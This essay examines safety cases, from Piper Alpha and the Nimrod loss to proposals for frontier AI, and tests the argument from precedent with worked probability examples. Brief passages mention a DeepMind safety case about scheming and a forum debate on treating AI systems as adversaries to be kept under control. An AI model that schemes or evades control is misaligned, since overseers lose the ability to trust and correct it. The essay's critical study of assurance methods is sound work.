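# Safety cases for frontier AI and the argument from precedent in security, medical devices and automated vehicles

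## What a safety case is and how it is reviewed

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft write safety cases, and in most of these industries a regulator reads them. The British Ministry of Defence adds that the case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and its aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, repeats the phrase in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. Engineers use the broader term assurance case for an argument of the same form about any property of a system, such as reliability. An assurance case about resistance to attackers is called a security case.

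Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with prescriptive rules. For much of the twentieth century, British safety law specified what companies had to install and how, usually after an accident had shown legislators what was missing. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011), a set of lecture slides by a safety engineer at the University of York, traces the move to safety cases to a few disasters, among them the Windscale nuclear accident of the 1950s, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash. Kelly points out that the industries concerned already had safety standards, but these were often prescriptive codes. Under a code, an inspector compares the plant with the rules. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to explain why the plant is safe, and nobody assumes that it is.

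Some researchers and companies want safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They argue partly from precedent, since security, medical devices and automated vehicles adopted the method despite objections that it did not fit. Safety engineers reply that those fields kept a bounded scope, a hazard analysis and independent review, and that the AI proposals lack these safeguards. A small example is the easiest way to see what each safeguard does.

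### A control system as an example

Safety engineers at York set out such a case in 2011, in a report on whether security could borrow the method. They wrote it for CESG, then the British government's authority on information security. The example uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation in which rectangles hold claims, slanted boxes hold the reasoning between them, circles hold evidence and rounded boxes hold context. Arrows run down from each claim to whatever supports it.

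The top-level claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, given a definition of the system and its role. Two lines of argument support this claim. The first is that the designers have eliminated one of the three hazards, kept the annual chance of another below one in a million, and kept that of the last below one in a thousand. The second is that the developers built the software with rigour suited to the hazards.

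Each branch ends in evidence. A mathematical proof about the design can support the claim that a hazard no longer exists. The two numerical claims need something like a fault tree, in which analysts trace a hazard back to combinations of component failures and calculate its probability from theirs. Fault trees work well for parts that wear out, such as relays, but badly for design mistakes such as software bugs, which are present from the start and have no catalogued failure rate. Software therefore has a separate branch. Its evidence is weaker, because records of a careful process show only that the developers took care, and careful developers still leave bugs. Engineers use the term "assurance deficit" for this kind of gap between what the evidence shows and what the claim needs.

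A pile of test reports is therefore not a safety case. Kelly, whose account the Military Aviation Authority follows, says that an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained. Safety case writers tend to neglect the argument, handing over the reports and leaving the reader to work out why the results support the claim.

The example also depends on a distinction between hazard and risk. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a valve that stays open when it should shut. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, which is why one of the two remaining hazards has a limit a thousand times stricter than the other. In Britain, those responsible must meet the limit and also make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal set the working meaning of this phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board*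 (1949), which allows an employer to leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. So a designer who has reached one in a million, and could halve that with a cheap sensor, must fit the sensor. Some American readers find it odd to set a goal without a number. Wilkinson, commenting on a paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, answers that courts had been interpreting the phrase for many years before Parliament built the 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act around it.

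### What each safeguard does

Bounded scope is a stated limit on what the system is, what it is for and where it operates. The case does not apply outside that limit. In the York example, the two context boxes state it. Suppose the one-in-a-million figure comes from a plant that calls on the protection system once in a hundred years, and the system fails on one call in ten thousand. The chance of failure is then one in a million per year. If the same equipment moves to a plant that calls on it every month, the expected failure rate is twelve times one in ten thousand, or 0.0012 per year, about 1,200 times the one-in-a-million limit. Without the context boxes, the top claim would cover both plants and be false for the second. Kelly holds that no one can argue for safety at all without considering the context of use.

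Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, done before anyone argues that each is under control. The Military Aviation Authority reduces a safety case to five questions: what the system is, what could go wrong, how bad it could be, what has been done about it, and what happens if the worst occurs anyway. The middle three relate to hazard analysis. The hazard branch of the York example covers three hazards. If there is a fourth that nobody has found, every claim about those three can be true and backed by sound evidence, and the control system can still kill someone. The diagram would not show that a hazard was missing. Misjudging a hazard's severity can also undermine the case. If the hazard with the one-in-a-thousand limit could in fact destroy the plant, the case would allow a catastrophe a thousand times more often than its own standard permits.

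Independent review is examination of the case by a competent party outside the developer. The diagram looks the same without it, so its absence is easy to overlook. Suppose the designers had instead reached one in a million with two protection channels that each fail on one call in a thousand, in a plant that calls on them once a year. If the channels fail independently, both will fail on one call in a million. But if both draw on one power supply that is dead one time in ten thousand, the true figure is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the limit. The person who assumed independence is unlikely to notice the error, but a reviewer who reads the fault tree and asks where the power comes from will find it quickly.

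When reviewers find a problem, some can only advise the developer or the customer, who may ignore them, while others can withhold permission the system needs to run. Britain has tried both arrangements on dangerous equipment.

### Piper Alpha and a regulator that could refuse

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and the oil and gas fires that followed destroyed the Piper Alpha production platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that "compliance with detailed prescriptive Regulations was not sufficient to ensure safety". Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, illustrates this with the rule that required water spray over the whole production deck. The pumps could lift only a limited amount of seawater to that height, so to comply the operator had to fit fine nozzles, which corrosion from the seawater kept blocking.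 Inspectors noted the blocked nozzles and the operator cleared them, but by the next inspection others had blocked. Only a few areas of the deck needed drenching, but the rule led the operator to spread the water across all of it. Zotov argues that a working deluge in those few areas could have put out the first fire early.

Cullen wanted operators to work out their own hazards and show how they controlled them. He described a safety case as the means by which the operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and he expected it to continue as a dialogue with a regulator. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, had the job of turning this into law. It consulted on a draft in February 1992, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written by the head of its new Offshore Safety Division. The government made *The Offshore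 Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* on 16 November that year, and all but one of the regulations came into force on 31 May 1993.

The 1992 Regulations tied each case to one installation. For a fixed platform in operation, the operator had to supply scale diagrams, a plan of the location, the types of operation, the maximum number of people aboard, and details of the plant and the arrangements for protecting people. For a mobile rig, the owner also had to give the limits of the environmental conditions in which it could work. These details defined the scope of each case. A separate regulation required compliance with the case, so an operator who stopped following a procedure promised in it broke the law.

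HSE could refuse to accept a case if it found the operator's reasoning inadequate, but it did not design platforms or specify details such as nozzles. Barrell told the Oil & Gas Journal, in *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, that his division had received well over 200 cases and had a two-year transition in which to assess them. After that, operating an installation in British waters without an accepted case would be illegal. Regulation 7 of the 1992 Regulations also barred an operator from decommissioning a fixed installation until it had sent HSE a case, at least six months ahead, and HSE had accepted it.

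HSE's interim evaluation of the 1992 Regulations reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. It found that managers generally supported the idea and that workers felt more confident about offshore safety. By the end of 1995, industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion, at the lower end of the forecast. These findings should be treated with some caution because HSE was judging its own regime, and disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence. A bad safety case can also make workers more confident. Still, the evaluation gives some reason to think that the money operators spent under the threat of refusal improved safety.

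### Nimrod and an adviser that signed

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969, also had a safety case. Regulations of September 2002 required one for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, drew up the first two phases between 2001 and 2005, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

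The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. He had no doubt that the fire was started by a duct carrying very hot air through a bay beside a fuel tank. He thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. It is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. In that case, the fuel valve and the duct both worked as designed, but they were dangerously close to each other. Analysing only which components might break will miss an accident like that, so a proper search for hazards is needed.

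The errors in the Nimrod case closely match the York example. The case described the hot duct as in use only when the engines started, but crews routinely ran it throughout the flight to feed a supplementary air-conditioning system. Any member of a Nimrod crew could have corrected this. The case also described the bay as having a fire detection and suppression system, but there was none. Haddon-Cave (2017) added in a speech to the nuclear industry that the crew could not have reached the fire either.

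The hazard analysis was worse. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet was having about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. It also missed the path from the refuelling overflow valve to the duct, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seep in through the joints. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, H73. At handover meetings in 2004 the company led the ministry to believe that it had finished the job, and the project team then rated H73 "Tolerable".

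An independent reviewer should have examined the work at this point, but QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial handover meeting, where its people asked no intelligent questions. It did not check whether BAE Systems had rated the risks properly, and it signed off the work without having read any of the company's reports. *Challenges for MoD ISAs* (David, 2012), a safety consultant's presentation on the independent assessors the ministry hires, partly explains these failures. Nobody had formally made QinetiQ the auditor, and its role was never clear. Its staff were anxious to stay on good terms with the project team and not to lose business. The assessor's customer holds the authority in such arrangements, so QinetiQ could have refused to sign and warned the ministry, but it could not have grounded the aircraft.

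An unclear role does not excuse signing unread reports, and Haddon-Cave still held the firm responsible. He called the whole exercise a "lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed an assumption, common to all three organisations, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the case into a "tickbox" exercise. He also pointed to pressure to save money. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a logistics organisation under orders to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and a project team focused on savings. A 1998 report had warned that shrinking resources threatened the airworthiness of the fleet, but people inside the ministry had dismissed it as "crew-room level" comment.

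The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reproduces BAE Systems' response that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". The claim has some merit, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it. But the worst errors in the safety case do not depend on the cause of the crash. Anyone who looked into the bay of another Nimrod could have seen that it had no fire suppression.

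Haddon-Cave's strongest claim is that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. No one can test this, though somebody in the air force knew about each of the overflow, the leaks and the continuous use of the duct. He concluded that the method was worth keeping but that the practice had deteriorated badly. Safety cases had become long, costly documents that outside consultants wrote to show that a platform was safe, when their purpose should have been to find what might make it unsafe. Operators at RAF Kinloss, a Nimrod base, did not know that the original case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it. He wanted the ministry to bring the work in-house, rename the documents "Risk Cases", and set up an independent airworthiness authority.

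The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, which is separate from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, so that no one office both writes the safety argument and approves it. The authority's manual repeats Kelly's warning that a safety case regime needs two sets of skills, one for building a case and one for challenging it, and that organisations often forget the second. According to David, by 2012 the ministry expected its independent assessors to ask hard questions and was ending the contracts of those who did not.

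## The argument from precedent and the engineers' reply

Two papers from 2024 shaped most of the later discussion of safety cases for frontier AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It introduces the safety case as a method "used in six industries in the UK", a figure taken from a 2016 review. Its procedure follows failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. It presents its arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). From civil aviation it takes the rule that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it must be.

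*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces how the method began in the industries that first turned away from prescriptive rules, then spread to defence and aerospace, and more recently to security, software and autonomous vehicles, which the paper calls AI-related industries. A chatbot has little in common with an oil platform, so the precedents from these late adopters, which also deal with software or attackers, should count most.

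Neither paper relies entirely on this history. Clymer and his co-authors use the six industries to introduce the term and base little of their argument on them. Buhl's group argues separately that writing the argument out helps developers and outsiders spot weak points in a risk assessment, and that developers can keep changing their methods as the technology changes. Those reasons would hold even if no other industry had ever written a safety case. Still, readers who learn that nuclear power and aviation use a method will tend to assume that it has proved useful there, and both papers benefit from that assumption.

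The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more guarded when it took up safety cases in 2024. It expected lessons from its early sketches to apply to later AI systems, but warned that frontier AI has unique characteristics and involves more uncertainty than the industries that already use safety cases, because it lacks established theory and practice.

### The engineers' reconstruction

In 2026 three researchers at the University of York, where Kelly worked, put the argument into logical form. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, set it out in four parts, which come to this:

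- Fact: industries where a failure can kill people have used safety cases.
- Premise: those industries offer useful scenarios and techniques that carry over to frontier AI.
- Conclusion: developers should use safety cases to assure frontier AI.
- Condition: if no relevant technique carries over, the premise becomes irrelevant.

The condition is there because a good safety record is evidence for the practice that produced it, not for everything that shares its name. If offshore operators did become safer after 1992, they did so by searching for hazards and describing a particular platform to a regulator who could refuse them. If an AI company writes a document with the same title but does none of this, the offshore record gives no reason to trust the document. Feakins and colleagues think people should then stop appealing to safety cases and describe the exercise as presenting evidence at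 the time of deployment.

They believe the AI proposals have gone some way in this direction. They compare the proposals with aerospace, where an engine is safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. Firing birds into the engine is one of many checks along the way. They read the AI cases as arguing mainly that testers found nothing bad at the end. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of a Google DeepMind case, makes a related complaint, listing limited hazard assessment among the gaps between the case and established practice.

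As written, though, the condition is too easy to meet. It fails only if *no* relevant technique carries over, and a GSN diagram is a relevant technique. Feakins and colleagues accept that every AI paper they surveyed draws on safety engineering in some way, so the inference survives on a literal reading. Their actual objection comes just before the four parts, where they say that the rationale breaks down if the fundamental methods are "deeply divergent", which is a matter of degree. A better condition would require AI developers to have adopted the particular methods that made earlier safety cases worth having. Under the current wording, a developer could meet the condition by borrowing the diagram and leaving out the hazard analysis, which would achieve little.

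The same point slightly weakens Buhl's separate case. Writing an argument down exposes a bad step in it, but does not reveal a danger that nobody looked for or ensure that a competent outsider reads the result.

Feakins and colleagues leave open the possibility that safety cases can work for AI. They expect some techniques to transfer, and they find partial counterparts already in use. AI companies' safety levels, which call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable, resemble the safety integrity levels that engineers set for a system based on how much risk it has to remove. They are less hopeful about formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about how software behaves, which have had trouble with programs far more modest than a large neural network. They think the argument from precedent could become a good one if developers did more of what the earlier industries did.

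*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on military AI, gives a harsher reply. It argues that the push to adopt AI defies the precedents set for earlier new technologies, because it lets technologists decide how much risk is tolerable, a decision that should belong to governing and legislative bodies.

### Three claims that people can mean

An advocate who points to the earlier fields could be making any of three claims, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

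The most modest claim is that a field that has never used safety cases can adopt them, even if it looks unlike earlier users such as nuclear plants and oil platforms. One genuine example is enough to prove this, and there are several candidates. Feakins and colleagues mention cars with machine-learning components, health care and high-rise buildings among the later adopters.

A bolder claim is that critics told the earlier fields that safety cases did not fit, the fields adopted them anyway, and so the same objection is poor evidence that safety cases will fail for AI. Supporting this claim takes more than one example, because it is about how well the objection predicts failure.

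The boldest claim is that frontier AI will succeed because other fields have. Supporting this claim requires some idea of how often such attempts succeed and some reason to think AI is a typical attempt.

No prominent advocate appears to have claimed in print that, in every field that later adopted the method, critics first called it inapplicable. Clymer's and Buhl's papers do not claim this for even one field. The closest thing to the claim is a 2024 exchange on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Buck Shlegeris, who works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, wrote in *Buck's Shortform* that the emphasis on safety cases might lead people to "anchor on relatively bad analogies to other fields". Safety engineers mostly deal with accidents, whereas the risks that AI companies want safety cases for involve an adversary, either a person misusing the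 system or the system itself. He thought attempts to adapt the method to adversaries were still experimental.

A commenter called Orpheus16 replied that this defeats only one justification for safety cases. Orpheus16 preferred the incentive argument that companies would do more safety research, and have less reason to race each other, if they had to show that risks were below an acceptable level. Orpheus16 added that other fields have similar arrangements, whose methods AI could adapt. Buck agreed that high-stakes industries often require positive evidence of safety. But he did not think this was true of industries that face adversaries, so in his view the proposal could not be justified as standard practice.

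That seems fair to both of them. Someone can defend safety cases for AI by their likely effect on companies, without citing a precedent, but they then have to argue for that effect directly and cannot also rely on aviation's reputation.

Buck also disagrees with the York researchers, who think that AI developers borrow too little from safety engineering. He doubts that developers should take it as their model. If he is right, the precedent would still be weak even if they adopted every method the engineers recommend. Adam Scholl, another participant, answered that a strong case for AI is difficult to make because of what researchers cannot yet do, not because of the nature of the subject, since alignment research set out to produce systems that are not adversaries. Buck conceded that he had assumed the systems must be treated as adversaries.

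Nobody in the exchange gave the reply that might seem obvious, that people once said the same about other fields. It is still worth testing in its strongest version, which is that in every field that now uses safety cases successfully, people first said they would not fit.

### What an objection can tell you

Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty fields tried to adopt safety cases and ten succeeded. In nine of the ten successes and nine of the ten failures, people objected early on that the method did not fit. Nine of the eighteen fields that faced the objection succeeded, so another field that faces it has a 50% chance of success, the same as before anyone objected.

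Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer and shows why. It says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often successes show the evidence ÷ how often failures show it).

Here the starting odds are 1 to 1 and the fraction is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, which is 1, so the odds don't change. A starting chance of 20% would also have stayed at 20%. Critics who raise the same objection against nearly everything don't help anyone predict which attempts will fail. But the advocate gains nothing by recalling the nine times the objection was wrong, because it was also right nine times.

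The strongest version does somewhat better. If *all* the successes faced the objection, the top of the fraction is 1. The bottom cannot be more than 1, so the fraction is at least 1, and facing the objection cannot lower AI's chances. This holds without any information about the failures. If only nine in ten successes faced the objection, the worst case is that every failure did too, and even then a 50% chance drops only to 47%.

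The assumption is weaker with only three recent precedents. If security, medical devices and automated vehicles all succeeded and all faced the objection, the observed rate is three in three. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate a rate from a few cases, adds one imaginary case that faced the objection and one that did not, which gives four in five. The worst case is then 44%. That is still a small drop, so the bolder claim holds up fairly well for an objection as general as "it does not fit here".

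Getting from there to a prediction of success is much harder. If critics raised the objection against every success and nine in ten failures, even odds of success would rise to 53%. To reach 80%, they would have had to raise it against every success but only a quarter of the failures, which is hard to believe.

Another reason the comeback does not answer the engineers is that they name particular things they think are missing, besides saying that the method does not fit AI. A specific objection may predict failure well even if the general one does not. Suppose that critics pointed to a specific missing safeguard in two of the ten successes and six of the ten failures. The fraction is then 0.2 ÷ 0.6, and a 50% chance of success falls to 25%. To dismiss the engineers because earlier critics were wrong, an advocate has to show that those critics made the same specific complaint and that their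 fields did well without fixing the problem.

Fields that adopted safety cases may often have fixed the problems critics raised. If critics say that a field's hazard analysis cannot cope with attackers, and the field then develops one that can, safety cases may succeed there partly because of the objection. An advocate who counts this as a case of the critics being wrong will draw the wrong lesson from it.

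### Counting only the fields that kept the method

Failures are much harder to see in practice than in the invented example. The list of six British industries includes only those that use safety cases, so it would leave out an industry that tried them for a few years and gave up. Studying success by looking only at what lasted is a mistake known as survivorship bias.

A list of successful users from the twenty fields above would contain nine that heard the objection and overcame it, and none in which the objection proved right. Suppose instead that a hundred fields had tried the method, that ten succeeded and ninety failed, and that nine in ten of each group heard the objection. The list would still contain the same nine stories, but 81 of the failures would have heard the objection too, so a newcomer that hears it would have a 10% chance of success, not 50%. Nobody could tell from the list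 which case they were in. To find out, someone would have to start with all the fields that considered the method at some date and follow every one of them, including those that quietly dropped it.

Safety engineering itself has a small example of missing failures. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) review what became of the field's main ideas from the 1990s and early 2000s. One was the argument pattern, a template that lets engineers reuse the structure of an argument that worked before. They found very little reported reuse, particularly between organisations, and attribute this mainly to how few people publish their experiences. Outsiders cannot tell whether engineers tried the patterns and dropped them, never tried them, or use them every day without writing about it. Another idea, building a large safety case out of modules so that a change in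 one part does not upset the rest, still had not clearly caught on. Both ideas were meant for industries that already used safety cases. If their spread between organisations is hard to trace even there, it is unwise to assume that techniques will reach AI companies just because they have been published.

A list of users also counts bad use along with good. In 2005 any such list would have included British military aviation, where the Nimrod's safety case described a fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have. The fact in the York reconstruction is that industries have *used* safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues introduce it by saying that the AI papers rely on industries having used them *successfully*, which needs separate evidence.

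### Whether safety cases improve safety

Habli and colleagues looked for that evidence and found little. They all work at York, where researchers helped develop the method, and Habli later co-wrote the critique of the AI proposals, so they are unlikely to be hostile to safety cases. The main study they found was a 2017 report for NASA, which drew seven claims from the literature, such as that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. But the report relied on interviews in which people described their own work and on a review of literature that contained very little systematic research. Other authors describe big projects that used safety cases and went well. The York researchers call these accounts "little more than detailed anecdotes".

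Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is "little empirical evidence for the efficacy of safety cases", but add that practitioners mostly consider them effective. That opinion carries some weight, since practitioners have seen the work done. But Habli and colleagues point out that, even in the very worst case, producing safety cases gives engineers the impression that the work is valuable. An engineer who has spent a year on one is very likely to think so.

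The shortage of evidence does not show that safety cases fail, because their effects are hard to study. Companies rarely publish their cases or share their data, there are no control groups, and hardly anybody pays for the research. The outcomes are also extremely rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 offshore installations each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. The chance of seeing no disaster in ten years is about 82%, or about 90% if a safety case regime halved the risk. Someone who thought the regime equally likely to have halved the risk or left it unchanged should, after ten years without a disaster, raise the probability that it halved the risk only to about 52%. Accident records on this scale cannot show within a reasonable time whether the regime works, which is why HSE's favourable evaluation of its own regime remains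 some of the better evidence.

Most other safety activities are no better supported. Habli and colleagues therefore think the useful question is whether a safety case regime does better than the alternatives, and where and how. Engineers who spend time and money on a safety case have less of both for other safety work. The main alternative is the kind of detailed, prescriptive standard that safety cases replaced. Buhl's group prefer safety cases for AI partly because rules would quickly become outdated. Richard Ngo, in a reply to Buck, worried that a regulator that can accept anything it finds convincing is easier to put under political pressure than one that has to check a list. Both points are plausible, and the precedents do not show which matters more, because little research compares the two approaches within the same industry.

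The weak evidence is a problem for both sides of the argument about AI. Advocates cannot say that safety cases have a proven record of preventing accidents, and the engineers cannot cite a controlled study showing that hazard analysis or outside review makes a safety case effective. The engineers rely on reasoning and on lessons from accidents. Their view fits the contrast between the offshore regime, where HSE could refuse a case, and the Nimrod, where the adviser signed reports it had not read, but the two cases also differed in many other ways.

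Habli and colleagues describe a study that would help. It would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a safety case written in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that an existing aviation software standard requires. Researchers would count the safety incidents caused by the software over five years in two systems, a conventional wheel-braking program in a piloted aircraft and a program that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. They suggest one plausible outcome is that a clearer and more rigorous argument has almost no effect on incidents with the braking program but reduces incidents with the taxiing program.

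They base the example on the McDermid Square, a chart in a 2007 Ministry of Defence standard that sets how much argument and evidence a safety case needs according to how unfamiliar the problem and the solution are. If the guess about taxiing is right, safety cases are most useful for new kinds of system, which would support their use for frontier AI more strongly than further precedents from oil platforms would. But the chart also requires more independence as novelty increases, so an AI developer that relied on it would need more outside scrutiny than the makers of the brakes.

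## Security cases

Of the later adopters of safety cases, security is the field closest to AI companies' concerns, because security engineers have to assume that somebody wants their system to fail. The field had ways of evaluating products before anyone suggested security cases. Spencer's *Assurance by Principle* (2023) traces these to the 1960s and 1970s, when governments wanted to handle sensitive data on commercial computers and needed to know whether they could trust them. The United States launched the first standard evaluation scheme in 1985. In the 1990s an international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced it and its European counterpart.

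Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory examines a product and how its makers developed it, and the product receives an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. A higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily a more secure product. Evaluations were slow and expensive, and people kept finding vulnerabilities in certified products. Buyers could see from the certificate that a product had passed, but not why passing should make it secure.

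In the 2000s a few groups tried to supply the missing argument. The British firm Praxis developed SafSec, a standard that brought safety and security cases together. In the United States, the Build Security In initiative published guidance for software developers, including *Arguing Security*, an article with a partial example case, drawn in GSN, about buffer overflows. These are coding mistakes that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory and sometimes take over the program. *Arguing Security* advises developers to demand more evidence for a claim when a successful attack would do more damage, and to build the case alongside an analysis of the threats.

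The York report of 2011, the source of the control-system example, came next. CESG commissioned it because its evaluators, who approved cryptographic products for government use, relied heavily on reading code by hand while the products kept growing. CESG's slides about the report, *Security Assurance Cases* (2011), list the benefits the agency hoped for. A written argument would help a team divide up an evaluation, show a new evaluator how an experienced one thinks, and preserve the reasoning behind earlier decisions, which evaluators sometimes treated like case law. The York team tried the method on a secure external keyboard and display for a mobile device. They derived security requirements from attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into ways of achieving it, then argued in GSN that the design met those requirements.

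### The objections and the replies

The York researchers compiled the main list of difficulties themselves, while recommending that CESG experiment with the method. Security is therefore a poor example of a field that adopted safety cases despite critics' objections. But the difficulties were real, and some led to changes in the method.

CESG notes that a control valve that fails does not encourage another valve to fail, whereas an attacker who gets past one defence moves on to the next. The one-in-a-million figure for a pair of protection channels holds only if their failures are independent, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one channel will try it on the other. If both run the same software, the flaw will work there too, and the second channel adds almost no protection.

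The York researchers replied that engineers reason in much the same way about safety and security. They can trace a security breach back to its causes with an attack tree, as they trace an accident with a fault tree. They can then set requirements that block those causes and argue that the system meets them. Safety engineers also know about failures with a common cause, such as two channels failing because they share a power supply. An attacker is in effect a common cause that deliberately targets both channels.

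A security case has to describe the attacker. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) went through an outline safety case for a device claim by claim and asked what would change if someone attacked the device. The hazards stayed the same, but the judgements about how likely they were to cause an accident changed, because those judgements were based on the assumption that nobody meant harm. They changed the top-level claim mainly by stating who the attackers are, what resources they have, and which defences outside the device the case relies on. Ordinary safety cases often leave such assumptions about the environment unstated.

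Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, use a fast-food coffee cup to show how a safety case can fail against a deliberate attack. Their original safety case assumes that nobody built toxic material into the cup, so it only has to deal with burns. That assumption is reasonable for accidents but doesn't hold if someone poisons the cup on purpose. The storage argument has a similar weakness, because keeping the cups dry and checking them weekly doesn't prevent tampering. The researchers added restricted access to the storeroom, tamper protection and vetting for the people who go in. The safety claims were about cups, but the security claims had to be about packages of cups, since an intruder would open a package. When they rewrote the argument around packages, most of the safety and security claims merged.

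Bandur's group disagree, at least in part, with engineers who hold that a system built to cope with careless behaviour will also cope with malice. Their example is a coffee cup lid, which can keep the coffee in when somebody knocks the cup over, but which a malicious person can damage without the customer noticing. This small example is most of their evidence that security can be added to a safety case, and they leave a systematic method for future work. A better result came from their earlier assurance case for sending software updates to cars over the air, which helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for securing such updates.

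Probability is a harder problem because nobody can look up how often a competent criminal will attack a particular pump next year, whereas engineers can measure how often relays fail. If the pump's makers improve the lock, the criminal may try harder or rob someone else. Safety engineers had already faced a version of this problem with software bugs, which have a separate branch in the York control-system example. Security engineers can also make the claim conditional. They claim that an attacker with certain skills and equipment will not succeed, rather than that a successful attack will happen less than once in a million years. Bloomfield and colleagues call the threats that engineers have chosen to withstand the "design basis". They consider resilience to anything worse, including threats that nobody has thought of, a much more formidable challenge.

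The conditional claim creates a problem for Britain's ALARP test, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk it would remove. No one can apply the test properly without estimating that risk. Bloomfield's group expect that showing security risks to be ALARP "will be problematical", and they offer no solution.

Hardening is difficult to fit into a case organised by hazard. Security engineers often add protection that does not address any particular threat, such as switching off services that a computer doesn't need, so there is no hazard to place it under. Safety engineers do this less, because extra functions can bring extra failures. The solution is to give hardening its own branch of the argument, which safety practice already allows. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three ways to justify a system, which engineers can combine: claims about how it behaves, compliance with accepted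 standards, and an analysis of its possible weaknesses. The buffer overflow case in *Arguing Security* is an example of the third, since it aims to rule out a kind of mistake regardless of who the attacker is.

A good security argument can go out of date even if nobody changes the product, because attackers improve. An offshore safety case can also become invalid if the operator changes the platform, but the sea does not adapt to the operator's defences. Bloomfield's outline divides the claim that a device works into one claim about the present and one about the future. The claim about the future originally covered only non-malicious events such as component failures. Adding security means arguing that the device will stay secure as attackers become more capable and its defences weaken. The researchers warn that this may greatly affect how long equipment can stay in service.

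According to CESG, people often say that safety problems come from poor requirements or design, while security vulnerabilities mostly come from coding mistakes. CESG suggests that this may only mean that security developers have less mature practices, and that a poor process can make it hard to produce an assurance case. This objection seems to me to support the method as much as it counts against it, because a developer who cannot explain how the code got its properties has learned something useful.

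A frank case may also help attackers, because it lists the system's weak points and explains what the designers are relying on. Bloomfield and colleagues add that even project management records and details of the development tools could help someone plan an attack. They therefore add a claim to the case that the system and the process behind it do not leak such information. This limits who can read the case, which reduces some of its value because fewer people can find its errors. Hardly anyone who flew or maintained the Nimrod could consult its safety case, although they would have spotted the errors in it.

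### A favourable verdict and little use

CESG summarised the 2011 York report as finding that the differences between safety and security were "likely to be incidental rather than fundamental". Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017), who also wrote the York report, said that these differences did "not appear to be insurmountable". Both judgements are about whether people could write useful security cases, and the three were much less encouraging about actual use. In 2011 they knew of no public large-scale use, only small case studies and promising experiments, and in 2017 use was still limited.

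In the most interesting of the early trials, T. Scott Ankrum wrote a security case for a National Security Agency system whose developers had worked to EAL 5, a demanding level that requires semi-formal design descriptions and extensive testing. He had already worked on expressing existing standards as structured arguments in *Structured Assurance Cases* (Ankrum and Kromholz, 2005). The York authors report that the security case exposed problems that the earlier documentation had not. EAL 5 documentation is plentiful, so the result supports Kelly's point that evidence needs an argument to explain it. But the trial covered only one system, examined by someone who already favoured the method, and no second team reviewed the same documents for the same length of time without drawing a diagram. A fresh reader might have found some of the problems anyway.

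CESG reacted cautiously, and its plan ended with "wait and see". It held a one-day workshop for its evaluators, who generally liked the idea, and planned to send some of them on a course in software for drawing assurance cases. The research team could recommend the method, but the evaluators would decide whether to use it.

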